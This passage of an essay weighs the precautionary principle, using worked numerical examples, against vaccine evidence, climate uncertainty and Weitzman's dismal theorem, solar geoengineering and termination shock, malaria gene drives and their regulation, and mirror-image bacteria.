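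Opponents could also argue that mass vaccination would make the virus itself more dangerous, and that this harm would spread. As a precedent, they could cite Andrew Read and colleagues (2015), who showed that vaccines against Marek's disease keep infected chickens alive without stopping them from passing on the virus, which lets very deadly strains survive. COVID-19 vaccines also prevent severe illness better than transmission. But immunity from infection, like immunity from vaccination, favours variants that can evade it. The Omicron variant, which evaded immunity far better than earlier ones, was first detected in southern Africa, where most people were unvaccinated, and it was less deadly per infection than the earlier Delta variant.

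Later evidence favours the vaccines, although estimates of their benefit vary widely. Oliver Watson and colleagues (2022) estimated that they prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year. Ioannidis and three co-authors put the figure at only 2.5 million from 2020 to 2024, or one death prevented for every 5,400 doses. In France, Laura Semenzato and colleagues (2025) followed 28 million adults under 60 for about four years and found that those who had received an mRNA vaccine were 25 percent less likely to die of any cause. Part of that gap probably arose because healthier people were more likely to get vaccinated, but the study would very likely have detected a common side effect that killed people within those four years.

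## Climate change and solar geoengineering

In arguments about climate policy, people who trust climate models often want to cut emissions of carbon dioxide (CO₂), while those who distrust them want better evidence first. In *Climate models and precautionary measures*, a short statement that Taleb co-wrote, Norman, Read and colleagues (2015) argued for cutting emissions even if nobody had a reliable model. They reasoned that there is only one planet, that nobody can reverse a mistake on that scale, and that harm from pollution grows faster than the dose. On this view, greater doubt about the models strengthens the case for cutting emissions.

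A simple calculation supports them. Suppose the best estimate of future warming is 3°C, the possible values follow a bell curve, and warming above 5°C would be catastrophic. Suppose also, for the last column of the table, that damage equals the square of the temperature change.

| Standard deviation | Chance of more than 5°C | Chance of more than 2°C | Average damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1°C | 2.3% | 84% | 10 |
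| 1.5°C | 9.1% | 75% | 11.25 |
| 2°C | 15.9% | 69% | 13 |

Doubling the spread of possible warming while keeping the best estimate the same makes the catastrophe about seven times as likely. It also makes warming less likely to pass 2°C, because that threshold is below the best estimate. Average damage still rises, because warming one degree above the estimate adds more damage than warming one degree below it avoids.

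The example keeps the best estimate fixed, but many sceptics would lower it. If the best estimate were only 1.5°C of warming, the standard deviation would have to be 1.75°C to give the same 2.3 percent chance of passing 5°C. The argument therefore works against people who say that nobody knows how much the planet will warm, but not against people who are confident that it will warm very little.

Uncertainty also makes emissions cuts more valuable. *Climate sensitivity*, S, is the eventual warming from a doubling of CO₂. If CO₂ rises from C₀ to C, the planet eventually warms by about

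ΔT = S × ln(C/C₀) / ln 2.

Emissions cuts that keep CO₂ to a doubling instead of a tripling prevent about 1.8°C of warming if each doubling warms the planet by 3°C, and 3.5°C if each doubling warms it by 6°C. Like insurance, the cuts help most when people most need them.

The claim that harm accelerates needs qualifying, because warming in the formula grows with the logarithm of the CO₂ concentration. With S at 3°C, a rise in CO₂ from 280 to 420 parts per million brings 1.75°C of warming, and a further rise of 140 parts per million brings only 1.25°C more. Harm still accelerates if damage is proportional to the square of the warming, since the second rise then does almost twice as much damage as the first.

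In *To Stewart Brand*, a letter to the environmental writer, Taleb (2013) suggested a much steeper curve. He wrote that a 20 percent drop in carbon might cut the harm by more than half, and that a 10 percent increase might double the risk. The first figure implies that harm grows faster than the cube of the dose, and the second implies growth at roughly the seventh power. He gave no evidence for either. CO₂ also accumulates, so a 20 percent cut in yearly emissions only slows the rise in the dose.

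The argument still depends on some climate science. Burning coal releases many substances, and people know that CO₂ is the main long-term problem only because of physics and measurement. Norman and his co-authors rely on that knowledge when they write that the human effect has been shown to be large enough to matter. Their argument works without a precise forecast, but it doesn't establish how fast a government should cut emissions or how much it should pay.

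### The dismal theorem

Economists usually weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the damage the cuts would prevent. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that the most extreme outcomes could decide the result of that comparison, however unlikely they are.

One reason is feedback. By itself, a doubling of CO₂ would warm the planet by about 1.2°C, but feedbacks such as melting ice add to that. If g measures the strength of these feedbacks, on a scale where 1 would mean runaway warming, then

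S = 1.2 / (1 − g).

When g is 0.6, S is 3°C. Warming soils also release greenhouse gases, and Weitzman used an estimate that this adds 0.067 to g, which raises S to 3.6°C. If g is 0.83, the same addition raises S from 7°C to about 11.5°C. Underestimating feedback slightly can therefore mean greatly underestimating the worst case.

Weitzman combined 22 studies and allowed for these extra releases. He put the chance of eventual warming above 10°C at about 5 percent, and above 20°C at about 1 percent, but called these figures "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates". They now look high, since the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) judged in 2021 that climate sensitivity was very likely between 2°C and 5°C, though this range excludes some of the slow feedbacks Weitzman included.

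Weitzman's theorem doesn't depend on those numbers. It starts from the fact that scientists must estimate the spread of possible outcomes from limited data. Suppose the best estimate of warming is 3°C and the standard deviation is equally likely to be 1°C or 2°C. The chance of more than 9°C is then about 0.07 percent, some 20 times higher than if the standard deviation were known to be 1.5°C. When Weitzman allowed for every possible spread instead of two, the distribution had a fat tail.

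He combined this tail with a common assumption in economics, that the value of an extra unit of consumption grows without limit as people get closer to having nothing. The average value of securing a little more for the future is then infinite. Taken literally, the *dismal theorem* implies that people today should give up almost everything to provide slightly more in the worst case. Weitzman avoided that conclusion by putting a very large but finite value on the survival of civilisation. The recommended policy depends heavily on that value, which nobody knows how to measure.

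The economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, simplified it to show which ones. Let c be consumption, with today's level set at 1. Near zero, suppose its probability density is proportional to cᵏ and its utility to −c^(1−α), where a higher α means a stronger aversion to large losses. Average utility is finite only if

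α < k + 2.

The average loss is finite when k = 1.5 and α = 2.5, but infinite when k = 1 and α = 3.5. In the second case, if an analyst ignores consumption below 1 percent of today's level, the average loss is 18 on a suitable scale. It rises to 198 if the cut-off is 0.01 percent, and to 1,998 if it is 0.0001 percent. People would starve long before consumption fell that far, so the average is infinite because it includes consumption levels with no practical meaning.

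Nordhaus also pointed out that a society with these preferences would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^1,000,000. He added that the theorem does not include policy. If nothing could stop the worst asteroids, the risk of being hit by one would be no reason to spend money on defence, however terrible the impact. Emissions cuts, by contrast, do reduce the chance of extreme warming.

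Nordhaus concluded that extreme events can matter a great deal, but that "no loaded gun" had turned up for climate change. He argued that evidence from past climates puts an upper limit on climate sensitivity, and that historical collapses in consumption don't have fat enough tails for the theorem to apply.

His distinction between strong and weak "tail dominance" is the most useful part of the exchange. Under weak dominance, the average loss is finite, but the tail still makes up much of it. Suppose warming has a 5 percent chance of destroying half the world's income and a 95 percent chance of costing 3 percent of it. The average loss is 5.35 percent, and the unlikely disaster accounts for nearly half of that. Such a risk is a good reason to cut emissions faster than the most likely outcome would justify, even though the average loss is finite.

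### Can emissions cuts be dangerous too?

The climatologist Judith Curry used the 2014 precautionary paper to argue against urgent cuts in CO₂ emissions. She doubts that climate change is a ruin problem. CO₂ spreads around the world, but she sees its effects as regional, with some places gaining and others losing, and she notes that a future ice age might be worse than a doubling of CO₂. In her view, an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits could not justify urgent global cuts, so only a threat of ruin could.

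She is right that a global cause doesn't prove a global catastrophe. Her conclusion is much weaker, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis also supports many cuts. Zeckhauser and Wagner, in *The Implications of Uncertainty and Ignorance for Solar Geoengineering*, note that the US government under President Obama put the damage from a ton of CO₂ at around $40, and that later estimates were as high as ten times that. Any cut that costs less than the damage it prevents is worth making, even if nobody faces ruin.

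Bacon, in *Replacing One Existential Threat with Another*, accepts Taleb's reasoning but applies it to the remedy for climate change, electrification. If the whole economy ran on electricity, a solar storm like the one in 1859 might destroy power grids around the world and stop food, water and transport at the same time. The danger is real, but much of it already exists because, as one of Bacon's readers replied, pumps and fuel depots need electricity too. Bacon's better argument is that an economy with several energy sources is less fragile than one that depends on a single system. That is a reason to protect the grid and keep some variety in energy sources, and it affects how governments should cut emissions more than whether they should.

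Some climate plans carry a more direct risk. They assume that people will grow huge plantations, burn the crops for energy and bury the CO₂. According to an IPCC report cited in Paul and Read's *Geoengineering as a Response to the Climate Crisis*, this could take up 25 to 46 percent of the world's arable and permanent crop land. Using that much land could threaten the food supply, which insulating houses or closing a coal plant could not do. Cutting emissions takes many separate steps, most of which can be corrected if they go wrong.

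### Solar geoengineering and termination shock

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth without removing any CO₂. According to Naked Capitalism's *Amid Efforts to Cool the Planet, Solar Geoengineering Draws Heated Debate*, researchers mainly study three methods: putting particles into the stratosphere, adding particles to clouds over the ocean to make the clouds reflect more light, and seeding high cirrus clouds with dust. The first method imitates volcanic eruptions such as Mount Pinatubo's in 1991, which put about 17 million tons of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it formed a reflective haze.

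The novelist Neal Stephenson, whose book *Termination Shock* is about a solar geoengineering project, thinks a serious programme would need to deliver several million tons of material to the stratosphere each year. He says one of the few existing aircraft that can fly that high carries about 4 tons, so delivering just one million tons a year would take 250,000 flights, or one every two minutes, day and night.

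The flights would also have to continue for a very long time, because about half the particles fall out of the stratosphere in eight months, while much of the CO₂ stays in the air for centuries. If people kept emitting CO₂ during the flights, the particles would hide a growing amount of warming. If the flights then stopped, most of that warming would return within a few years, an effect called *termination shock*.

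Suppose the particles mask 1°C of warming, and it returns over five years. The planet would warm at 2°C a decade, about eight times as fast as in recent years. The final temperature would be no higher than if nobody had used geoengineering, but farmers, cities and wild species would have far less time to adapt. Breakthrough Journal's *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering* argues that such rapid warming is the most plausible route to a climate catastrophe, because societies have coped fairly well with slow warming.

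In Taleb's terms, solar geoengineering could resemble a bet that pays $1 in most years and costs $200 in a bad one. Tang and Kemp (2021) similarly argue in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?* that it would make the likely outcomes milder and the unlikely ones much worse. Decades of pleasant temperatures would be poor evidence of safety, because the danger would depend on how much warming the particles were masking.

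### The precautionary case against it

Neither the 2015 statement nor Taleb's letter to Brand mentions solar geoengineering. The letter does say that people can predict the effect of removing something new, such as carbon pollution, better than the effect of adding something. The 2014 paper also warns against adding an intervention to ward off a threat. Curry reads that warning as an argument against geoengineering, which is a natural interpretation but her own rather than the paper's.

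Taleb's co-author Read does draw that conclusion. Paul and Read argue that nobody can test geoengineering with due caution, because small trials and computer models can't show what it would do to the whole planet. Only full deployment could show that, and by then it might be too late. They add that geoengineering would make the Earth system more complex and give it more ways to fail, and that a world already under stress from warming might be unable to keep up the flights it depends on. They prefer to cut emissions and restore forests, which fits Taleb's via negativa.

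They understate how much anyone can learn in advance. They invoke the butterfly effect to argue that nobody can reliably predict the results, although Read and his co-authors had dismissed a similar worry in 2014. Although the exact weather on a given day is unpredictable, the average effect of a haze is easier to predict. Soon after Pinatubo erupted, climate scientists correctly predicted the temporary cooling that followed.

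The evidence from volcanoes still has large gaps. Zeckhauser and Wagner mention a 2018 study, published 27 years after Pinatubo erupted, of how the eruption affected harvests. It concluded that crops gained from less heat but lost about as much from changes in sunlight. A volcanic haze also clears within a few years, so it can't show how fifty years of particles would affect monsoons or ecosystems.

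Starting gradually would help at first, because if a small amount of haze disrupted rainfall, people could stop and the particles would soon fall out of the air. Early geoengineering is therefore much easier to reverse than the spread of a transgene in wild grass. But a slight cooling is hard to tell apart from natural variation, and stopping becomes more dangerous as the haze thickens, so it might no longer be safe to stop by the time a harmful effect was clear.

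Paul and Read also fear *moral hazard*, meaning that the promise of a technical fix would weaken efforts to cut emissions. Wagner, in *Geoengineering*, warns against blaming every unwelcome reaction on moral hazard, but a politician could still use the promise as an excuse. Paul and Read's pessimism about governments is a more difficult problem for their argument. They call geoengineering recklessly risky "if there is a real alternative path", but they also say that governments are very unlikely to take that path. If they are right, the realistic alternative to geoengineering is severe warming rather than forest restoration.

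### Can backups prevent a sudden stop?

The geoengineering researchers Andy Parker and Peter Irvine think that people exaggerate termination shock. McKinnon reports their argument in *The Panglossian politics of the geoclique*. They argue that hiding less than 0.1°C of warming would cause no significant shock, and that a programme could end safely if it took fifty years to phase out each degree of cooling. They say that after a sudden stop, there would be a few months to restart the flights before temperatures rose much. They recommend spreading the equipment over many countries, keeping backups, and guarding it as countries guard power plants.

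McKinnon, a political philosopher, replies that these "relatively simple" policies require decades of trust between rivals. She also points out that spreading the equipment across countries can make the programme more likely to stop. Suppose China makes the aircraft, Russia the nozzles, Iran the sulphur compounds and Canada the monitoring systems, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of failing in a given year. Because the programme needs all four, its chance of failing that year is 3.9 percent. If each country had a complete system of its own, the chance of all four failing that year would be 1 in 100 million.

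However, complete systems bring a political danger. A country with its own backup would gain great power if everyone else's equipment failed, so it might have a reason to sabotage theirs. Parker and Irvine assume that governments would not be wantonly irrational. McKinnon answers that governments have had overwhelming reasons to cut emissions for decades and have not done so.

McKinnon concludes that planners should start from the worst cases. She follows the philosopher Henry Shue, who argues that people should act against a massive loss without waiting for an exact probability if they understand how it could happen, the conditions for it are building up, and the cost of prevention is not excessive. McKinnon thinks people would lose little by not researching geoengineering, since they would miss only some opportunities. That holds if the world will avoid extreme warming by other means. If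 it won't, missing the chance to develop an emergency measure could do great harm, so she would also have to consider the worst case of not doing the research.

### Thin and thick deployment

Tang and Kemp treat the amount of cooling as the most important choice. They judge that a small, well-coordinated programme would carry negligible risk of global catastrophe. Heavy use by rival countries, each with its own preferred temperature, could cause too much cooling, damage the ozone layer or lead to war. They don't expect the direct side effects of the particles to be catastrophic, though they can't rule it out. They worry most that a separate disaster, such as a nuclear war, would stop the flights and cause rapid warming (termination shock) when people were least able to cope.

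They cite a definition of termination shock as warming of at least 0.3°C a decade, and calculate that hiding about 0.6°C of warming would be enough to cause it. A stricter definition lowers this to about 0.4°C. The boundary between a thin and a thick programme is therefore well below 1°C, and many proposals aim to hide more than that.

A long programme would also give disasters more time to happen. At fifty years per degree, phasing out 2°C of cooling would take a century. Tang and Kemp cite one model in which the chance of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia is 0.9 percent a year. If that figure is right and stays constant, the chance of such a war within a century is about 60 percent. The estimates they cite for a severe solar storm range from 0.46 to 20.3 percent per decade, so nobody can say with confidence how likely a forced stop would be.

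Parker and Irvine answer that even a much poorer world could afford to restart the flights. World income would have to fall by more than 90 percent before the flights cost the largest economies over 1 percent of their remaining income. Tang and Kemp doubt that governments would act just because they could afford to. During the COVID-19 pandemic, three billion extra vaccine doses would have cost at most $120 billion and brought benefits worth $17.4 trillion, yet countries didn't produce enough.

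Tang and Kemp call heavy reliance on geoengineering imprudent, but leave open whether it would be worse than warming. They also doubt that a limited programme would stay limited, since later governments could thicken the haze whenever cutting emissions was unpopular.

### Omission and commission

Zeckhauser and Wagner think that opponents of geoengineering make a basic mistake about risk. People tend to judge *errors of commission* (harm done by acting) more harshly than *errors of omission* (harm done by failing to act), but Zeckhauser and Wagner want to weigh them equally. They imagine a cancer patient who is offered an experimental transplant that adds 4 percentage points to the risk of dying from the treatment. The patient should accept if the transplant improves the chance of long-term survival by more than that. Doctors may hesitate because they would be blamed more for a death they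 caused than for one they failed to prevent, but blame matters far less than survival.

The patient, though, can consent and would receive both the benefit and the harm. Geoengineering might cool one country and reduce another's rainfall, and nobody has the authority to consent for everyone. This is a good reason to worry about who decides, but it doesn't settle whether they should use it, because the countries that suffer most from warming didn't consent to the warming either.

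Warming is partly a harm of commission, because people cause it by burning fossil fuels. Stephenson describes this burning as an uncontrolled geoengineering experiment that has been running for 200 years, and he finds it odd that small studies of cooling cause more alarm. If harm by commission deserves extra weight, so does the harm from emissions.

Zeckhauser and Wagner argue, more surprisingly, that greater uncertainty about the harm from geoengineering makes geoengineering more attractive on average, because this uncertainty is strongly correlated with uncertainty about warming. They only outline their model, but an example with invented numbers shows how the claim could be true.

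Suppose damage from warming is the square of the temperature rise, and geoengineering halves the rise but has side effects that add 7 units of damage on average. If warming is known to be 3°C, total damage is 9 without geoengineering and 2.25 + 7 = 9.25 with it, so it is narrowly not worth using. Now suppose warming is equally likely to be 1°C or 5°C, and the side effects add 2 in the mild climate and 12 in the harsh one. Average warming is still 3°C, and the side effects still add 7 on average.

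| | Without geoengineering | With geoengineering |
|---|---|---|
| **Mild climate (1°C)** | 1 | 0.25 + 2 = 2.25 |
| **Harsh climate (5°C)** | 25 | 6.25 + 12 = 18.25 |
| **Average** | 13 | 10.25 |

Geoengineering is now the better choice because uncertainty increases the average damage from warming, and geoengineering removes most of that increase. The correlation didn't cause the change, since the average damage with geoengineering is still 10.25 if the side effects cause damage of 12 in the mild climate and 2 in the harsh one. Correlation matters only indirectly, because people who are very unsure about geoengineering for reasons that also apply to warming must be very unsure about warming too.

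The result depends on the assumption that uncertainty adds more to the average harm from warming than to the average harm from geoengineering. If the harm from side effects in the harsh climate is 18 instead of 12, the average harm with geoengineering rises to 13.25, and geoengineering becomes the worse option. Zeckhauser and Wagner believe that uncertainty about warming matters much more than uncertainty about geoengineering, but they call this speculation.

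Correlation can even weaken the case for geoengineering, because a remedy is less useful if its side effects are worst when people need it. Suppose people can wait until they know whether the climate is harsh or mild, and use geoengineering only if it is harsh. The average cost is then about 9.6 if the side effects are worst in the harsh climate, but only 4.6 if they are worst in the mild one.

The table also leaves out termination shock. Suppose that a sudden stop to geoengineering in the harsh climate raises the cost from 18.25 to 60. A 13 percent chance of such a stop is enough to cancel geoengineering's advantage. The worst outcome also becomes 60 with geoengineering, compared with 25 without it, so anyone who chooses by the worst case should reject geoengineering, though they should accept it if a sudden stop were impossible.

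Zeckhauser and Wagner recommend research, followed by experiments unless the research finds a serious danger. They don't propose immediate deployment. An opponent of large-scale use could accept much of this, because better knowledge of side effects would help show whether to assign the harsh climate a cost of 12 or 18.

### Research, private ventures and bans

Researchers and officials disagree about whether even that research should go ahead. Singer (2023) describes two open letters on opposite sides. In January 2022, a group of scientists called for an International Non-Use Agreement, under which governments would not fund the technology, allow outdoor experiments or deploy it. In 2023, another group called for more research. *Governance for a Ban on Geoengineering*, a guest post for the geoengineering governance group C2G2, also uses the precautionary principle to oppose outdoor tests.

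Harvard researchers abandoned a planned stratospheric experiment in 2024 after years of opposition. But in May 2025 ARIA, a British government agency, announced a programme of about £57 million that included small outdoor experiments. The programme focused on whether cooling methods could work safely and did not fund deployment.

Private companies have also started work on solar geoengineering. Luke Iseman, a founder of the American start-up Make Sunsets, launched balloons of sulphur dioxide and sold "cooling credits" to pay for them. He told reporters that a couple of balloons would have no measurable effect on global temperature, and that he hoped to create urgency about research. A much larger venture, the Israeli-American company Stardust, raised $60 million in October 2025 to develop reflective particles. Williams (2025), in *‘Dimming’ the sun is a bad idea; tech bros make it worse*,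 called the funding round record-breaking and warned that such companies are largely unregulated. She also cited a poll in which two-thirds of climate researchers expected someone to attempt large-scale deployment by 2100 and 9 percent did not.

Some governments have responded with bans. Mexico announced one in 2023 after Make Sunsets launched balloons there. In 2024 Tennessee banned the release of substances intended to change the weather or sunlight, and in 2025 Florida made it a crime. Some supporters of the American laws believe that ordinary aircraft trails are secret chemical spraying, a claim that no evidence supports.

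A ban in Florida can't protect the state from particles that another country releases, because winds carry them around the world. If only cautious governments give up the technology, the less cautious ones will decide how to use it. The bans also treat small tests and large programmes alike, although a test that releases a few kilograms of particles can't hide enough warming to cause a termination shock. The case against such a test has to rest on what it might lead to. A programme that hides a whole degree of warming could cause a termination shock, and any agreement on programmes of that size would have to cover every country able to launch the planes.

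## Gene drives and other organisms built to spread

A gene drive could keep spreading for years after people stopped releasing it, whereas geoengineering particles soon fall out of the air once the flights stop. Crop genes sometimes escape from farms by accident, but scientists design gene drives to spread through wild populations.

An animal has two copies of most genes and passes on one at random, so a gene present in only one copy reaches half the offspring. A gene drive can raise that share to more than 90 percent, according to GeneBites' *Decoding Life* (2026). In the most common type, the drive copies itself onto the partner chromosome in the cells that make eggs and sperm.

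Let q be the drive's share of all copies of the gene in a population, and d the share of offspring that inherit it from a parent with one copy. If the animals mate at random, the share in the next generation is

q′ = q² + 2q(1 − q)d.

For an ordinary gene, d is 0.5, so q never changes. The table starts with q at 1 percent and sets d at 0.95 for the drives.

| Generation | Ordinary gene | Drive | Drive whose carriers leave 20% fewer offspring |
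|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| 4 | 1% | 12% | 5.3% |
| 6 | 1% | 37% | 12% |
| 8 | 1% | 80% | 27% |
| 10 | 1% | 99% | 56% |

An ordinary gene as harmful as the one in the last column would fall to about 0.1 percent in ten generations. The drive spreads anyway, and in this model it could begin to spread even if its carriers left only 53 percent as many offspring as other animals. Taleb and his co-authors trust natural selection partly because harmful variants usually die out while they are still rare, a protection that a drive removes.

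Similar genes occur naturally. The P element, a piece of DNA that copies itself within the genome, spread through the world's wild fruit flies in a few decades of the twentieth century, and the flies are still common. So a gene can sweep through a species without disaster, but the P element, unlike some gene drives, was not designed to wipe out the species that carries it.

### Drives against malaria

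Malaria killed about 610,000 people in 2024, 95 percent of them in Africa. Children under five accounted for about three-quarters of the African deaths, according to Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos*. The World Health Organization warned in October 2026 that Africa was off track to meet its malaria targets, according to allAfrica's *WHO Warns Africa Off Track On Malaria Goals* (2026).

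A *suppression* drive shrinks the mosquito population, for example by making females infertile. An *alteration* drive leaves the mosquitoes alive but stops them from carrying the parasite. Tanzania's Transmission Zero project is working on alteration, according to allAfrica's *Tanzanian Researchers Adopt Gene Drive Technology As a Promising Tool Against Malaria* (2026). Either kind can be *self-sustaining*, meaning a small release can spread indefinitely, or *self-limiting*, meaning it fades out or stays near the release site.

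Both suppression drives and alteration drives have worked in caged mosquitoes. Kyros Kyrou and colleagues (2018) put a self-sustaining suppression drive into two caged populations of *Anopheles gambiae*, one of Africa's main malaria mosquitoes, at a starting frequency of 12.5 percent. The drive reached every mosquito within 7 to 11 generations, and both populations died out. Andrew Hammond and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in larger cages that imitated natural conditions, and the populations died out within a year. Adriana Adolfi and colleagues (2020) tested an alteration drive in an Asian malaria mosquito, and it reached more than 95 percent of the insects within 5 to 11 generations.

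Resistance could still defeat a drive in the wild. Hammond and colleagues (2017) followed an earlier suppression drive for 25 generations. It spread at first and then declined, because some mosquitoes had mutations that blocked the drive and left them fertile. Kyrou's team chose a target that rarely tolerates mutations, and they found no such resistance. But if one mosquito in ten million had a resistant version of the target gene that still worked, an experiment with 10,000 mosquitoes would have only a 0.1 percent chance of including one, while a wild population of a billion would include about a hundred.

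Pueyo (2026) argues in *Weapons of Mosquito Destruction* that people could already eradicate malaria and any mosquito species they choose. The cage trials don't justify that much confidence, and nobody has yet released an engineered drive into the wild.

Resistance makes a drive less useful, but it also limits the damage, because a species that evolves resistance can recover. If that species is a mosquito that carries malaria, its recovery could endanger people. Adults in places with constant malaria have partial immunity, which they lose if the disease disappears for years. When malaria returned to the highlands of Madagascar in the 1980s, after control programmes had lapsed, it killed tens of thousands of people. A drive that worked for ten years and then failed could have a similar result unless health services were ready.

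### What would disappear with the mosquito?

C.M. Collins and colleagues (2019) reviewed the predators and competitors of *Anopheles gambiae* and found no predator that depends on it. The closest candidate was an East African jumping spider that prefers blood-filled mosquitoes but also eats other species. For most predators, the mosquito is a small part of a varied diet.

This is fairly good evidence against a collapse of the food web, although Collins and colleagues had to rely on scattered studies, and nobody has removed the species from a large region to see what happens. A more likely problem is that another mosquito would take its place and might carry a disease of its own.

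A drive spreads through mating, so it should stay within one species and the close relatives it breeds with. This limits both the harm and the benefit. A drive in *Anopheles gambiae* would do nothing about *Anopheles stephensi*, an invasive Asian mosquito that is spreading malaria in African cities.

National borders would not contain a gene drive, however. Diana Huestis and colleagues (2019) hung nets from balloons in Mali and caught malaria mosquitoes up to 290 metres above the ground. They calculated that the wind could carry the insects up to 300 kilometres in a night. Charleston Noble and colleagues (2018) found in models that even a drive weakened by resistance would often invade neighbouring populations after a small release. One country's approval could therefore lead to a drive spreading across a continent, much as a decision to release a moth in the Caribbean ended up threatening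 cacti in Florida.

### Does Taleb's rule forbid them?

The best-known arguments against drives appeal to precaution without using Taleb's criteria. Truthout's 2017 article *Gene Drives* calls for a permanent ban, arguing that regulation works best when regulators can correct mistakes and have only a few possible harms to check, as with aircraft. A drive meets neither condition, because nobody can recall it or test its effect on every species it might touch. The first point is strong, but the second would also rule out most pesticides, which the article accepts, and it treats every untested effect, however small, as a reason for a ban.

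The Petrie-Flom Center's *Of Risk and Gene Drives* (2019) dismisses fears of catastrophe as speculation and points to the record of genetically modified crops. That record is a weak precedent because a gene drive can spread without the farmers that most crops depend on.

This section extends the rule in *The Precautionary Principle* from crops to gene drives, which the paper doesn't discuss. The rule's first question is whether harm can spread, and harm from a self-sustaining drive clearly can. A crop gene would have to escape, persist and gain an advantage by chance, but a drive's designers build those steps in.

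The second question is how bad the harm could get. Losing a mosquito species would be irreversible, but no one has described how it could lead to global ruin. The answer might be different for a grass that feeds a continent's grazing animals. The Rathenau Instituut, a Dutch research body, similarly concludes in a case study on precaution that the risk depends on which animal or plant is modified.

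A malaria drive therefore fits the rule's description of how harm spreads much better than maize does, but it doesn't clearly meet the condition of ruin. People who think a mere suspicion of ruin is enough would still forbid it, while those who require a plausible path to ruin would weigh the ecological risk against the deaths from malaria. If a drive halved those deaths, each year of delay would mean about 300,000 more deaths.

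### How local can a drive be?

Suppose the wind carries a self-sustaining drive into a neighbouring country, where it starts as one in a million copies of the gene. In the model above, it would make up more than half of all copies after 21 generations, or about two years. Reducing the number of arrivals a thousandfold would delay this by only about 11 generations.

Some gene drives, however, are designed to limit their own spread. A *daisy-chain* drive has several parts, and each boosts the inheritance of the next, but nothing boosts the first. If carriers of the first part leave 20 percent fewer offspring than other mosquitoes, its frequency falls to about 1 percent of its starting level after 20 generations, and the other parts then lose their advantage in turn. Another design spreads only where its carriers make up a large share of the population, such as half. A few migrants therefore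 can't establish it elsewhere, and people could reverse its spread where it was released by adding enough ordinary mosquitoes.

If these designs work as intended, a drive moves from the systemic column of Taleb's table to the local one. People could then try it in one district and stop if something went wrong. But a rare genetic accident might turn a daisy chain into a self-sustaining drive, a danger its inventors pointed out. If the chance were one in a billion per released mosquito, releasing a billion would give a 63 percent chance of at least one such accident. The design therefore has to be judged at the scale of its eventual use, because a continent-wide programme might be unsafe even if a single trial was safe.

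Local drives also cost more, because people have to keep releasing them in place after place. A self-sustaining drive would be cheap because it persists, but its persistence also makes it dangerous. Malaria programmes had $3.9 billion in 2024 against a target of $9.3 billion, according to Think Global Health.

Kevin Esvelt, who helped to invent this kind of drive, and Neil Gemmell argued in 2017 that self-sustaining versions resemble invasive species and are unsuitable for conservation. Researchers at the University of California have proposed starting a malaria project on the islands of São Tomé and Príncipe, where the sea would act as a barrier, though mosquitoes also travel on ships and planes.

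### The votes and the raid of 2025

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) has more than 1,500 members, including states, government agencies and conservation groups. On October 14, 2025, its members adopted a policy on synthetic biology, the design or alteration of living things by genetic and engineering methods. The next day they narrowly rejected a moratorium on genetically engineering wild species, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 9–15 October 2025* (2025). Truthdig's *Conservationists Endorse the Age of Synthetic Biology* reported 88 percent support for the policy and a one-vote defeat for the moratorium.

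IUCN (2025) describes the policy as a framework for deciding case by case, with precaution and the consent of Indigenous peoples and local communities. The policy neither supports nor opposes the technology, and it doesn't bind governments.

The proposed moratorium took its version of precaution from the Rio Declaration, not from Taleb. IUCN's *Moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems* (2025) calls such engineering irreversible and warns that modified organisms may cross borders uncontrollably. That is true of a self-sustaining drive but not of every modified animal. Years earlier, Target Malaria, a research project supported by the Gates Foundation, had released modified males in the village of Bana in Burkina Faso, as Springer Nature Communities' *Entomological lessons from the first release of genetically modified mosquitoes in Africa* describes. These males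 were sterile, so they could leave no descendants. A moratorium limited to self-sustaining drives would have fitted its stated reasons better, and might have won the one vote it lacked.

Target Malaria's next release went worse. On August 11, 2025, its researchers released about 16,000 male mosquitoes in the village of Souroukoudingan, according to *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria* (Kupferschmidt, 2025). The males father almost only sons but carried no gene drive. Target Malaria says it had permits from two national agencies and the agreement of the villages. A week later the authorities suspended its work, and on August 22 the government ended the project. Kupferschmidt also describes a disinformation campaign and a raid on the laboratory. *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project* (APAnews) reports that the government said it would destroy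 the remaining samples and that a local coalition had objected to the release.

Taleb's criteria give little support to this halt, because the genetic change did not boost its own inheritance and the release was small. Opponents could reasonably say that the project's long-term aim was a gene drive. But banning the early steps also prevents researchers from gathering the evidence needed to judge the later ones.

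Burkina Faso has meanwhile made progress against malaria without a gene drive. Its reported deaths from the disease fell from about 3,500 in 2024 to just under 2,000 in 2025, according to allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026). Many deaths go unreported and one year proves little, but a country that refuses a gene drive can still fight malaria in other ways.

Djibouti began releasing self-limiting mosquitoes, which carry no gene drive, in 2024, and LSHTM's *New study to evaluate genetically modified mosquitoes for malaria control in Djibouti* announces further research there. In August 2026 the mosquito biologist Fredros Okumu argued in Think Global Health that African countries should test gene drives themselves instead of rejecting them because of rumours. But a self-sustaining drive is built to spread, so the decision to run the first open field test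 may also be the final decision to release it.

### Mirror-image bacteria

Many of life's molecules could exist in a mirror-image form, as a left hand mirrors a right. Nobody has made a living thing from such molecules. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including the Nobel laureates Jack Szostak and Greg Winter, published a request in the journal *Science* that nobody try to make one. One of them, Kate Adamala, had worked towards making a mirror cell but stopped.

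The scientists feared that mirror-image bacteria could escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and that natural enemies might not keep the bacteria in check. They wanted researchers not to create such bacteria, and funders not to support the work, unless there was compelling evidence that it would be safe. Like Taleb's rule, this puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead, but the scientists based their position on biology, not on his theory.

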